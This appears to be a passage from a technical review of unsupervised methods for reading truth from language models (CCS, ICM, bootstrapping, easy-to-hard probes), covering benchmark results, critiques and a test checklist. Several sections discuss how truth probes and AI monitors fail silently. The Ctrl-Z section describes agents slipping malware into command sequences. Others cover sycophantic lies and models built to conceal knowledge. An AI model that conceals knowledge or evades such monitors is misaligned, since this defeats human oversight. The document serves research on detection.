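Large violations of the rules of probability count against reading a probe's output as a credence, but they don't show that the model has no credences, because the measurement may be at fault. Li and colleagues took probabilities from the output of one model, Qwen3.8-27B, in two ways. When they used the probability of the first word of its answer, the sum of the values for a statement and its negation differed from one by 0.293 on average. When they asked the model to write the probabilities out, the average difference was 0.122. A better probe might likewise find more coherent values in the same activations.

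A probe could pass these tests without measuring the model's own beliefs. Suppose majority opinion is right on 80% of a balanced set of questions, and a probe gives 0.8 to every text the majority accepts and 0.2 to every text it rejects. The probe obeys the negation rule because its outputs for each pair add up to one, and it is perfectly calibrated because 80% of the texts it rates at 0.8 are true. But it would still output 0.8 for a popular myth that the model represents as false.

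## Choosing labels for coherence instead of training a probe

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) uses a language model's output instead of a probe on its activations. It labels every item in a dataset, for example as "true" or "false", by searching for labels that don't contradict each other and that let the model easily predict each label from the others. The researcher then trains the model on these labels as if people had written them. Wen, Ankner and colleagues introduced the method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* in June 2025 and revised their results in January 2026.

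### The score

Each item contains a claim, such as a proposed solution to a maths problem, and ends with "I think this Claim is". ICM puts all the other items and their labels into the prompt and reads the probability that a base model gives to the item's own label. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is called mutual predictability:

P = Σ log p(label of item i, given item i and all other labelled items)

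P is zero if the model is certain of every label and negative otherwise. A second quantity, I, counts contradictions under simple rules. Two different answers to a maths problem can't both be true, for example, and response A can't be better than B while B is better than A. The full score is

U = α·P − I

where α is usually 50.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
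2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The table adds invented probabilities to show how the score works. The formula for I counts each contradictory pair twice.

| Labels for 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | P | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, true, true | 0.8, 0.8, 0.1, 0.7 | −3.11 | 2 | −157.3 |
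| false, true, false, true | 0.9 for all | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| true, false, true, false | 0.7 for all | −1.43 | 0 | −71.3 |
| true, true, true, true | 0.95 for all | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

Changing the label of statement 3 from "true" to "false" turns the first row into the second and raises the score by 136. The new label is easier to predict, and it also makes the other three easier to predict because it appears in their prompts.

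The last row has the highest score despite its two contradictions. A model prompted with only "true" labels will confidently predict another "true", and with α at 50 the penalty for contradictions is too small to offset this. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing U still left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

### The search

A dataset of 2,560 items has 2²⁵⁶⁰ possible labellings, so ICM builds one up step by step:

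1. Label eight items at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another item, favouring unlabelled ones that share a logical rule with items already labelled. The search can also return to an item and relabel it.
3. Give the item whichever label the model finds more likely, given the other labels.
4. If this creates a contradiction between two items, try every consistent pair of labels for them and keep the one with the highest score.
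5. Keep the changes if U has risen. If it has fallen by an amount d, keep them with probability exp(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and shrinks as the search continues.
6. Return to step 2.

Occasionally accepting a lower score helps the search leave a poor labelling that no single change would improve. The rule also favours easy items. Each new label adds a negative term to P, so it lowers U unless it makes the other labels easier to predict. At the start, if the other labels are unaffected, a label with probability 0.9 lowers U by 5.3, and the search keeps it 59% of the time. A label with probability 0.6 lowers U by 25.5, and the search keeps it 8% of the time. The high-probability labels then serve as examples for the harder items.

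Starting the search with eight random labels is a compromise. With no initial labels, the model had too little context to understand the task, and with random labels on every item, the search often got stuck. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

### Comparison with true labels and crowd labels

The main experiments used base versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters for the GSM8K maths problems and 70 billion for the other tasks. The table shows accuracy on test items. The second column is for the untrained model's own answers, and the others are for the model with each set of labels.

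| Task | No labels (%) | ICM labels (%) | Human or true labels (%) | GPT-4o's labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48 | 77.0 | 78.1 (true) | 75.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 90.9 | 92.0 (true) | 81.9 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 68.0 | 65.5 (crowd) | 65.2 |
| Author's gender | about 65 | 79.7 | 80.5 (true) | 77.0 |

ICM came within about a point of true labels on the three tasks that have them. On Alpaca, where the task is to compare pairs of responses, it beat crowd workers' labels by 2.5 points. Only one worker labelled each training pair, while the test labels came from a majority vote of four people. So the result shows that ICM can be better than a single noisy judgement, but not that it is better than human judgement in general.

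The author-gender task was meant to test an ability that models have and people mostly lack. Each item pairs a blog post by a man with one by a woman, and the task is to identify the man's post. Five annotators reached 60% on a sample of 100 test pairs, 20 points below ICM. Their labels would have been poor training data, so the unsupervised method clearly did better than human supervision. But this task is an easier case than questions about popular myths, because few people have written down an opinion about who wrote a particular blog post, and the model therefore has no widespread wrong answer to repeat.

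Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, then used these labels to train a reward model, which scores responses during reinforcement learning. For these long texts, they replaced prompting with repeated fine-tuning. They divided the data into parts and relabelled each part with a model trained on the rest.

A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored the assistant as highly on average as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The assistant scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding. The first version of the paper made a stronger claim about a weaker model, reporting that a Claude 3.5 Haiku assistant outperformed its human-supervised counterpart. The Sonnet reward model trained on ICM labels was less accurate on average than the one trained on 5,000 human labels.

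### A preference for the sun

To show where ICM fails, Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one contained the word. When they asked Llama 70B to judge which poem was better, ICM did no better than guessing.

No unsupervised method could have discovered this preference, since neither the poems nor the instructions revealed it. But the failure also shows that coherence alone doesn't determine which labels ICM finds. Labels based on the word "sun" are consistent with each other, and a model that saw enough of them could probably infer the rule. The search still didn't find them, because Llama's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM can only elicit concepts already salient to the model.

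For truth, this means the model must both represent it and treat it as the natural meaning of "true" for the items in question. The poem experiment doesn't test cases where the model represents truth but another feature is more salient. Canavan and colleagues tested such cases with related methods, most of which followed the most salient feature.

### How much simpler techniques achieve

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM account for its results. They tried simple techniques on the same four datasets, leaving out the explicit search for mutual predictability.

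The first was to put a few examples with random labels into the prompt. Four such examples raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, accuracy with a single randomly labelled example was within a point of accuracy with several correctly labelled ones. Much of the gain over the model's unaided answers therefore comes from showing it the format of the task. Formatting also affected the original baselines, whose prompts ended in a stray space that led the model to predict a number. Removing the space improved accuracy.

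The second technique repaired contradictions in the model's own answers. For example, if the model marked several answers to a maths problem as correct, the researchers kept only the one it was most confident about. Fine-tuning on the repaired answers almost matched fine-tuning on true labels for GSM8K and Alpaca, but not for TruthfulQA.

The third was bootstrapping, in which the model labels some items and then sees those labels as examples when it labels more. On GSM8K, random examples could raise accuracy only to about 61%, while correct ones raised it to 68%. Two rounds of bootstrapping helped close this gap. On the author-gender task, one round was enough to match correct examples. Using only the labels the model was most confident about in each round added little once there were several rounds.

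These results suggest that the computationally intensive search is mostly unnecessary on these datasets. In the online discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a researcher who mentored the follow-up work wrote that he had become more sceptical that mutual predictability is "load-bearing". But bootstrapping may increase mutual predictability indirectly, since each round picks labels that fit the previous ones. The experiments show that most of the benefit is available without calculating the score, but they don't rule out that coherence between items matters.

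Shrivastava and colleagues also question two of the original results. On TruthfulQA, they say, the consistency rule used information about the true labels, because it required two answers to the same question to get the same label whenever both were true or both were false. Suppose several answers each name a different wrong city as the largest in Europe that isn't a capital. Under the rule, either all of them are true or none is. They can't all be true, so the rule reveals that they are all false. However, accuracy fell only moderately when Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule, so the leak probably explains only part of the result.

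On the author-gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues found that the model reached about 75% without examples and about 78% with correct ones, which leaves little hidden ability for ICM to bring out. The model does much better than people, but most of that advantage was already visible in its output without examples.

They could not reproduce ICM's results with the published code, although Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were the same. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items. On author gender, it peaked at about 65% and fell to 60%. A researcher without true labels couldn't see these peaks and so wouldn't know when to stop the search.

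The search also requires a lot of computation. Each step has to recalculate the probability of every label so far, so labelling 256 items takes at least about 33,000 calculations. This took hours on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 items in about 40 minutes.

With more than ten times as much training data, true labels raised accuracy by about another 10 points, while the simple unsupervised techniques mostly gained nothing or fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test whether ICM has the same problem.

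### Moral judgements

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied ICM to questions where people disagree about the right labels. They used four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On 2,024 everyday judgements from Norm Bank, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice, ICM's labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. The chat versions of the same models were less accurate, with or without labelled examples in the prompt.

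On ETHICS, a benchmark that covers several moral frameworks, ICM helped most with commonsense judgements and least with utilitarian ones, where the task is to pick the more pleasant of two situations.

| Model | Commonsense, before and after ICM (%) | Utilitarian, before and after ICM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65, 86 | 52, 60 |
| Mistral 7B | 67, 96 | 49, 60 |

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the people who labelled the benchmarks, so the results show only that base models represent common moral opinion. That may be enough for someone who wants a model to follow widely shared norms.

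Alizadeh and colleagues also tested for social bias with 8,094 statements that combine a human right with a group of people, such as "women have the right to equal pay". Base models made errors on 11.97% of them, chat models on 9.85% and ICM on 4.1%. The test measures how consistently a model affirms these rights, so a method that answered "true" every time would make no errors. ICM's consistency rules are supposed to prevent it from giving every item the same label. Without a matching set of false statements, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement reflects better judgement.

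### What changes from CCS

The consistency rules in ICM work like the negation rule in CCS, since "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" are in effect a contrast pair. Mutual predictability also connects different questions. In CCS, answers chosen by coin toss can have zero loss because the loss is calculated separately for each pair. In ICM, each of these answers would be hard to predict from the others. With 20 questions, P would be −13.9 if the model gave each label a probability of 0.5, compared with −2.1 at a probability of 0.9. ICM therefore penalizes random labels, but not labels that follow a simple rule the model can pick up from the prompt.

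ICM also uses what the model has learned about the meanings of words. Reversing every answer can leave the CCS loss unchanged, but in the example about lying and honesty, the reversed labels scored lower because the model assigns a higher probability to "true" as the label for true statements. This difference in score usually identifies which group of statements is true.

ICM needs only the probabilities of the labels, so it can work without access to activations. The researcher doesn't have to choose a layer or normalize anything. However, ICM can't find information that is present in the activations but doesn't affect the model's output under any prompt.

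ICM was 10 points more accurate than CCS on GSM8K, 28 on TruthfulQA and 15 on Alpaca. But the two methods differ in more than their objectives, because ICM trains the whole model on its labels, while CCS fits a linear probe to one layer. Shrivastava and colleagues compared the objectives more directly by building a probe inspired by mutual predictability, which did about as well as CCS on several datasets. They think this is because both methods look for labels that the activations separate by a wide margin. ICM's lead may therefore come mainly from training the full model.

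### When the coherent labels are wrong

A set of popular misconceptions can be highly coherent. Suppose a model assigns a 99% probability that a text about 20 medical myths was written by an expert, who rejects all of them, and a 1% probability that it was written by a believer, who accepts all of them. Given the believer's labels for 19 myths, the model assigns probability 1 to the believer's label for the twentieth. The same is true of the expert's labels, so P is zero for both sets. The rarity of believers doesn't affect the score, because each label is predicted from the other 19, which are enough to identify the writer.

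Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, analyse a related score that doesn't have this problem. The model predicts each label in turn from the earlier ones only, so the score measures how likely the whole set is. The believer's labels would score log 0.01 = −4.6 and the expert's log 0.99 = −0.01. Qiu and colleagues note that philosophers have raised a similar concern that when beliefs all support one another, the support may be circular.

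In practice, ICM's search may still favour the expert, because it starts with few labels, when the model's prior matters more. The 90.9% on TruthfulQA also shows that ICM doesn't automatically reproduce common misconceptions. However, the model's training data probably includes many corrections of these known misconceptions, and it can't include corrections of mistakes that nobody has discovered yet.

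Qiu and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that most coherent but false sets of beliefs conflict with something in the training data and so score lower. They concede it is an open question whether this is enough to single out one answer. They also prove that, among a class of methods that penalize complicated labellings, using the best available model of the data maximizes a lower bound on accuracy. But they define accuracy as agreement with the process that generated the data, so if that process includes a mistake that nearly everyone makes, repeating it counts as accurate.

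One experiment by Qiu and colleagues gives some evidence that coherence is a sign of honesty. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard maths problems and deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A model with only 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged each solution separately. But the honest solutions scored higher on a measure of how much solutions to related problems helped to predict one another. It is hard to make an invented error fit with everything around it, whereas a sincere misconception shared by millions of writers already comes with supporting claims that fit together.

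## Tests closer to real use, and what a reliable method would need

CCS and ICM got their best results on datasets where the correct answer was usually the most prominent difference between the texts, about half the claims were true, and every question had an answer. These properties are not guaranteed for questions beyond human ability. In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues published tests on datasets that each lack one of these properties, and none of the methods they tried was reliable on all of them.

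### The methods compared

The study used the base versions of Llama 3.1. Most experiments used the 8-billion-parameter model, those on questions without right answers used the 70-billion-parameter model, and those on judging computer commands used both. The models had to judge each claim without first reasoning in writing.

| Method | True labels used in training | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
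| Zero-shot prompting | none | how much the model prefers "true" to "false" |
| Random few-shot | none | the same, after examples with random labels |
| Bootstrapped few-shot | none | the same, after examples the model labelled in earlier rounds |
| Random probe | none | an untrained direction |
| CCS and PCA method | none | a direction fitted to contrast pairs |
| Easy-to-hard probe | easy questions only | a supervised probe trained on which of two numbers is larger |
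| Golden few-shot and supervised probe | the hard questions themselves | ceilings, unavailable in real use |

The researchers used bootstrapping in place of ICM, which takes far more compute to run. For CCS, the PCA method and random probes, they chose whichever sign gave the higher AUROC, and they took all activations from the layer where CCS did best on ordinary maths problems. Both choices help CCS, so its scores are closer to an upper limit than to what a user without labels would get.

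### When another feature stands out

Each prompt in the maths test gave two solutions to a GSM8K problem, one right and one wrong, and asked whether the first was more correct. In one version, the prompt added that a professor had given a particular answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. In the other versions, one randomly chosen solution had extra exclamation marks and question marks, or used the past or future tense.

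The professor's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the altered punctuation, and within 2 with the altered tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement with a person is more salient to the model than punctuation or grammar. That is plausible, but they infer the salience from the same drop in accuracy it is meant to explain. Measuring beforehand how strongly each feature separates the activations would test the explanation.

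The professor's answer also differs from "Banana" and "Shed" in the 2023 distraction experiments because it is evidence about the correct answer. A reader who couldn't do the calculation would be right to trust it, and nothing in the model's input showed that the researchers had chosen it at random. A method that moves towards the professor's answer may therefore be detecting a reasonable judgement. But it is still unsuitable for finding the answer the model computed itself, which an overseer would need when the professor is wrong.

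Cluster normalization made no appreciable difference in the test with the professor, although it had raised the accuracy of CCS by 21 points when a character called Alice gave an opinion on film reviews. This may be because Alice only ever said "positive" or "negative", which gives two clean clusters, while the professor names a different number for each problem and the network has to match that number to one of the solutions.

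Two further datasets needed no planted feature. LIAR contains political statements with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. With a prompt about political leaning, the predictions of all the methods mostly matched the political label. With a prompt about factual correctness, the predictions of every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method except the ensembles of PCA probes still agreed more with the political label than with the factual one.

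Some of this failure may come from missing knowledge, since a model with 8 billion parameters can't know every voting record or budget figure that politicians cite. But missing knowledge alone would produce guesses unrelated to either label. The methods instead sorted the statements by party, even though the prompt contained a different question.

Tests on Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, gave a similar result. When the task was to identify sexually explicit comments, the predictions of every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method except bootstrapped prompting tracked general toxicity about as closely as they tracked sexual explicitness, or more closely. The only way to steer a method without labels is to word the question clearly, and on these datasets that was often not enough.

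### When nearly every answer is the same

Someone looking for rare failures will have few or no examples of them. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the GSM8K training set from 0% to 100%, then tested how well each method ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones.

CCS and the PCA method became much worse when all the training solutions were correct, but when all of them were incorrect, both methods did at least as well as on balanced data. In theory, they should fail in both cases, because normalization removes truth along with the answer word when every claim has the same truth value.

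The researchers call this surprising and leave it unexplained. One possibility is that wrong solutions are wrong to different degrees. In the toy model of normalization, every false claim has t = −1. If instead t is −1 for solutions with an obvious mistake and 0 for those with a subtle one, in equal numbers, the paired differences keep a variance of 1 along the truth direction after normalization, so a probe can still find that direction. If correct solutions all look equally correct, with t = 1, no variance is left along it. One test would be whether the effect disappears when all the wrong solutions contain the same kind of mistake.

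The test was also lenient, because AUROC depends only on the ranking. In the earlier example where 90% of the answers were "yes", the misplaced cut-off reduced accuracy to 69%, but the AUROC would have been 0.998. A method can therefore score well on this test and still give wrong answers until somebody corrects its cut-off.

Results were worse on Ctrl-Z, a dataset closer to real monitoring. Each item is a sequence of ten computer commands from an AI agent doing a system administrator's job. In the malicious sequences, the agent also downloads and runs a harmless stand-in for malware. In the training sets, 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe.

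When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe on the 70-billion-parameter model exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87. The share of safe examples couldn't affect this probe because it had learned only from comparisons of numbers. On the smaller model, the same kind of probe reached 0.67, although CCS reached 0.75 there with balanced data.

Unsupervised methods struggled even on balanced Ctrl-Z data. In a post about the study, Canavan and colleagues attribute this to salient features such as answer length, but their paper describes safe and malicious sequences as similar in length. Another possible explanation is which model wrote the commands. According to the paper, a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A detector that recognized only the weaker model's style would have an AUROC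 of 0.58 + 0.42/2 = 0.79, so scores in this range are poor evidence that a method detects malice.

Even 0.87 is less useful than it sounds when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sequences are malicious, and the scores of malicious and safe sequences follow bell curves of equal width. A cut-off that catches 80 of the attacks would also flag about 2,240 safe sequences, so only about one alarm in 29 would be real.

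### When there is no right answer

A useful method should give middling scores to questions that are too hard for the model or that have no factual answer, so that a high score is informative. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with liberal and conservative claims about what the law or government should do, such as how far the right to bear arms should extend.

They measured the result by relative confidence, the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences among the maths solutions. If G is the set of maths scores, P the set of political scores, and μ their averages, then

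relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

If a method scores right maths solutions 2 and wrong ones −2, in equal numbers, and scores every political claim 0, its relative confidence is 1. If it instead scores half the political claims 2 and half −2, its relative confidence falls to 0.5. The last term in the formula lowers relative confidence when a method only separates the two subjects. For example, if maths scores average 3 and political scores average −3, each with a variance of 1, relative confidence is 0.05.

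Some methods ranked maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 0.6. When both sets have the same average score, a relative confidence below 0.6 means the political scores vary at least two-thirds as much as the maths scores. CCS failed by learning to tell maths from politics, and bootstrapped prompting failed by labelling all the liberal claims as correct.

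The supervised probe did much better, but it was trained on political claims labelled 0.5, so it may have learned to recognize politics rather than uncertainty. Canavan and colleagues also concede that the mixture is unrealistic because the two subjects are easy to tell apart. A better test would mix maths problems the model can solve with similar-looking ones it can't. Still, the results show that none of these methods provides a usable "don't know" by default. This is unsurprising for CCS, since its loss penalizes uncertainty.

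### Ensembles and easy labels

Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first is an ensemble, which sums the scores of many probes in the hope that some track truth even if the most prominent one doesn't. They used 128 or 256 random probes, or the same number of PCA directions, taken in order from the largest variance down.

One way to combine the probes is by consensus, adding them one at a time and reversing a probe's sign if it disagrees with the ensemble so far on at least half of the training items. This stops the probes from cancelling each other out, but it doesn't remove any of them, so if most of them tend to track political opinion, their sum will too.

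The second remedy uses labels for easy questions to choose among features found in the hard ones. In the ensembles, probes that do well on the easy questions get more weight. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on these questions counts about 55 times as much as one at 0.5, but in an ensemble of 128 where all the others are at 0.5, it has only 30% of the total weight. A simpler version trains a single probe to minimize a weighted sum of the CCS loss for the hard questions and an ordinary supervised loss for the easy ones.

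The PCA ensembles were the only method that avoided picking up political leaning on LIAR, but they still picked up toxicity on Civil Comments. Giving every probe's scores the same variance, to stop a few prominent directions from dominating, lowered accuracy on the maths problems with the professor's opinion. The remedies sometimes beat the older methods but did not reliably overcome any of the difficulties.

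For unbalanced data, the researchers also suggest, but didn't try, using a weak classifier such as zero-shot prompting to roughly label the training set, then resampling it so that about half its items are probably true. This would carry over the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier sorted political statements by party, for example, the resampled set would be balanced between parties rather than between true and false statements.

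### Why failures stay silent

A supervised classifier that has learned the wrong thing usually does badly on held-out labelled examples, so the problem can be detected. Unsupervised methods are most useful where no such examples exist, and their users can check only the loss, the confidence of the scores, their stability under rewording, and agreement with other methods. All of these can look fine when the answers are wrong. In LLaMA 30b, probes had almost no loss but were right only about half the time. On LIAR, most methods agreed about which statements to accept because they all sorted them by politics.

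Checking a sample by hand helps only if people can recognize a failure, and even then it is slow. In the monitoring example above, the detector leaves about 7,680 sequences unflagged, 20 of which are attacks, so a reviewer would have to read nearly 400 unflagged sequences, on average, to find each missed attack. If people can't recognize the misconduct, reading won't find it, and they can't tell whether the detector raises no flags because the AI system is behaving well or because the detector is broken.

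Developers therefore have to find the failures beforehand, by testing the method on questions whose answers they know but withhold from it. Canavan and colleagues warn that standard benchmarks are too easy for this. Simple techniques already come close to true labels on some of them, so a good score doesn't show that a method is robust. The researchers add that their own datasets have the same limitation, because real tasks may contain problems that nobody has thought to test.

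### Whether to keep trying

Farquhar and colleagues were pessimistic about the whole approach in December 2023. They had spent a long time trying to turn CCS into a deception detector, which would compare what the probe found with what the model claimed. A poll of five of the six authors found them more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to help directly in making AI systems safe, and 70% confident that the same was true of the wider class of unsupervised methods based on consistency.

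Their main reasons are that there is no argument for expecting the CCS loss to find truth and that an advanced system would probably represent the knowledge of many simulated agents. They also think researchers can easily fool themselves when success depends on so many choices, such as the probe, the training procedure and the prompt.

Another reason, which they give in a footnote, is that fully consistent probabilities for a large set of related claims are impractical to compute, even approximately. They suspect it would be easier to build a superintelligence that could overpower everyone else than one whose beliefs are mostly coherent. If so, stricter consistency rules could backfire, because a consistent set of simulated beliefs might pass them while the system's real, slightly inconsistent beliefs failed.

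One commenter replied that a base model such as Chinchilla has no knowledge of its own, only something like an average human opinion, which the network then adjusts to suit the writer of the text. The commenter would look for this opinion about halfway through the layers, and expects a model to have its own view only after training has given it a consistent character. If this is right, failures on base models are weaker evidence about tuned ones. But a CCS probe that detects "Banana" instead of the average opinion has still failed at the easier task of finding that opinion.

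Farquhar and colleagues distinguish methods that must work on any network, even in the worst case, from methods that only need to work on typical networks. They never expected consistency to be enough in the worst case, since a dishonest reporter can also be consistent. They accept that partial solutions are possible for typical networks, but add that training with labels will often be feasible there, which removes much of the reason to avoid labels.

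Their estimate for CCS has held up well. CCS failed in different ways on each of the difficulties that Canavan and colleagues introduced, even with its sign and layer chosen favourably. The 70% estimate is harder to judge. ICM belongs to the wider class, and the chat assistant trained on its labels in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* scored about as well on average as one trained on human labels. This is a practical success, but it doesn't show that ICM solves the original problem, because people could have labelled the same data.

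Farquhar and colleagues said they would reconsider if someone proposed a loss with a strong reason to expect it to find the system's own knowledge, or an objective test of whether a method has found it. ICM's score has a better rationale than the CCS loss, but that rationale is a reason to expect agreement with patterns in the model's training data, which include shared human mistakes. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, likewise see no strong reason to expect their methods to bring out superhuman knowledge.

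The case for continuing is that a method can be useful without solving the whole problem. In the discussion of that post, a team member wrote that a technique that solved 90% of the problem on realistic stress tests, including tests built by other people, would be worth using wherever 90% helps. This is sensible for tasks like ranking items for human review, where catching even a few more problems is useful, but much less reassuring for a system that might behave badly only in the remaining 10%. The reader who prompted the reply worried that developers would keep patching a method until it passed the latest benchmark, which is a good reason to insist on tests by outsiders.

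### Training on easy questions instead

The main alternative is easy-to-hard generalization. Labels for easy questions fix the probe's sign from the start and give the researcher some control over which feature it learns. In the Ctrl-Z experiment, the method also gave the best result on unbalanced data, but the probe was no more robust to political leaning or overconfidence.

A probe trained on easy questions can fail on questions that are only slightly harder. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* used statements about which cities are in which countries. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on statements about two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", had an AUROC of only 0.57 on similar statements about five. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the information was in the activations, but the first probe didn't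 detect it. The model can probably judge the two-city statements by comparing two facts, while the five-city statements require counting.

Probes trained on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, were also much less accurate on sums with two or three. This result is less informative because correct and incorrect sums with three operations were hard to separate at all, so there may have been little for any linear probe to find.

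Other studies find that transfer depends on how closely the tasks are related. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes generally fail on new tasks but transfer among several sets of factual questions. When the researchers limited each probe to a few of the numbers in an activation, probes for different tasks used almost entirely different numbers.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes on Llama 3.3 70B transferred well among five kinds of truth, such as empirical and logical truth, but failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model says what the user wants to hear. This matters because training on human ratings tends to produce such lies. The failure was larger in chat models than in base models, so the tuning that creates the need for checking may also make easy-to-hard probes less effective. Probes trained on all the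 kinds of truth and lying together worked well on all of them. A general direction therefore exists, but finding it required labelled examples of the lies.

Larger models may narrow the gap. Bao and colleagues found that as models became more capable, truth probes transferred to negated statements on more topics, and the choice of probing method mattered less. The rise from 0.67 to 0.87 on Ctrl-Z between the smaller and larger Llama models fits this trend. If it continues, labels for easy questions would become more useful as more questions become too hard for people to answer. A member of the team behind the Ctrl-Z tests cautioned that training on easy data doesn't work that well when the hard data are different enough.

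For now, neither approach is better in every case. Labels on easy questions can't reveal a feature that matters only in the hard ones, while unsupervised methods can find such a feature but can't identify what it represents. Methods that combine the two are therefore more promising in principle than their 2026 results suggest, but they can't exclude the human simulator, because it answers every easy question correctly.

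### Describing a better judge

Evaluation-conditioned training, which Harris and colleagues introduced in 2026, changes the model's training instead of searching its activations. Each training prompt describes the judge who will score the answer, including the judge's weaknesses. When the trained model is used, the prompt describes a better judge than any in the training data. The hope is that the model learns to fit its answers to the description, and knows enough to answer as an ideal judge would want.

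In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was asked whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The reward for wrongly agreeing with the user depended on how suggestible the judge was. Each prompt stated the judge's suggestibility, which ranged from 50% to 150% in training and was set to 0% in the final test. In that test, the false-positive rate (how often the model wrongly agreed with the user) was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% after the same training without the suggestibility stated. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. But in three of the nine training runs, the model still tended to agree with the user.

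In the other experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on politically slanted answers, with or without a description of the slant, and then asked it for unbiased ones. The share of even-handed answers was 49.8% without descriptions and 64.8% with them. The original model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the method prevented only part of the harm from the slanted data.

These are early results on small models, and they don't yet address knowledge that people lack. In the addition experiment, correctly rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned 0.5 to 1.5. Honesty therefore earned a higher reward whenever the judge's suggestibility was below 100%. The researchers needed the correct sums to calculate these rewards. The model had to generalize from fairly strict judges to a perfectly strict one. On questions nobody can answer, it would have to generalize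 to a judge who knows more than any person. It might instead answer as the best human expert would, which would again make it a human simulator, only a more competent one.

### A checklist for new methods

The failures above suggest tests that a method should pass before anyone relies on it. Each test uses questions whose answers the testers know but withhold from the method until scoring.

1. Plant rival features, and measure how well the method predicts each of them as well as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues ask for evidence that a supposed knowledge feature doesn't also track something else. The rivals should include a trusted person's mistaken opinion and a contrast that occurs naturally, such as political leaning, because a method can ignore altered punctuation and still fail on these. People other than the method's developers should choose them.

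2. Vary the share of true claims in the training set, including sets with no true claims and sets with nothing else. Report accuracy at the cut-off the method sets for itself as well as AUROC, which hides a badly placed cut-off.

3. Include questions the model can't answer, and check that their scores fall between those of clear truths and clear falsehoods. They should resemble the answerable questions in subject and style, so that a method can't pass by telling two subjects apart.

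4. Test the method on models that conceal what they know. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, set out three requirements for such models. The model should withhold an answer only where its overseer would also fail to find it, keep withholding it under attempts to draw it out, and demonstrably still have the knowledge. If a few prompts are enough to extract the answer, success proves little about the method. If the model has lost the knowledge, failure proves nothing either.

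5. Fix the probe's sign, layer and settings before looking at any test labels. Labelled easy questions are a fair way to do this if they would also be available in real use. An AUROC of 0.25 on the hard questions should then count as 0.25, because a monitor with the wrong sign would clear the malicious commands and flag the safe ones.
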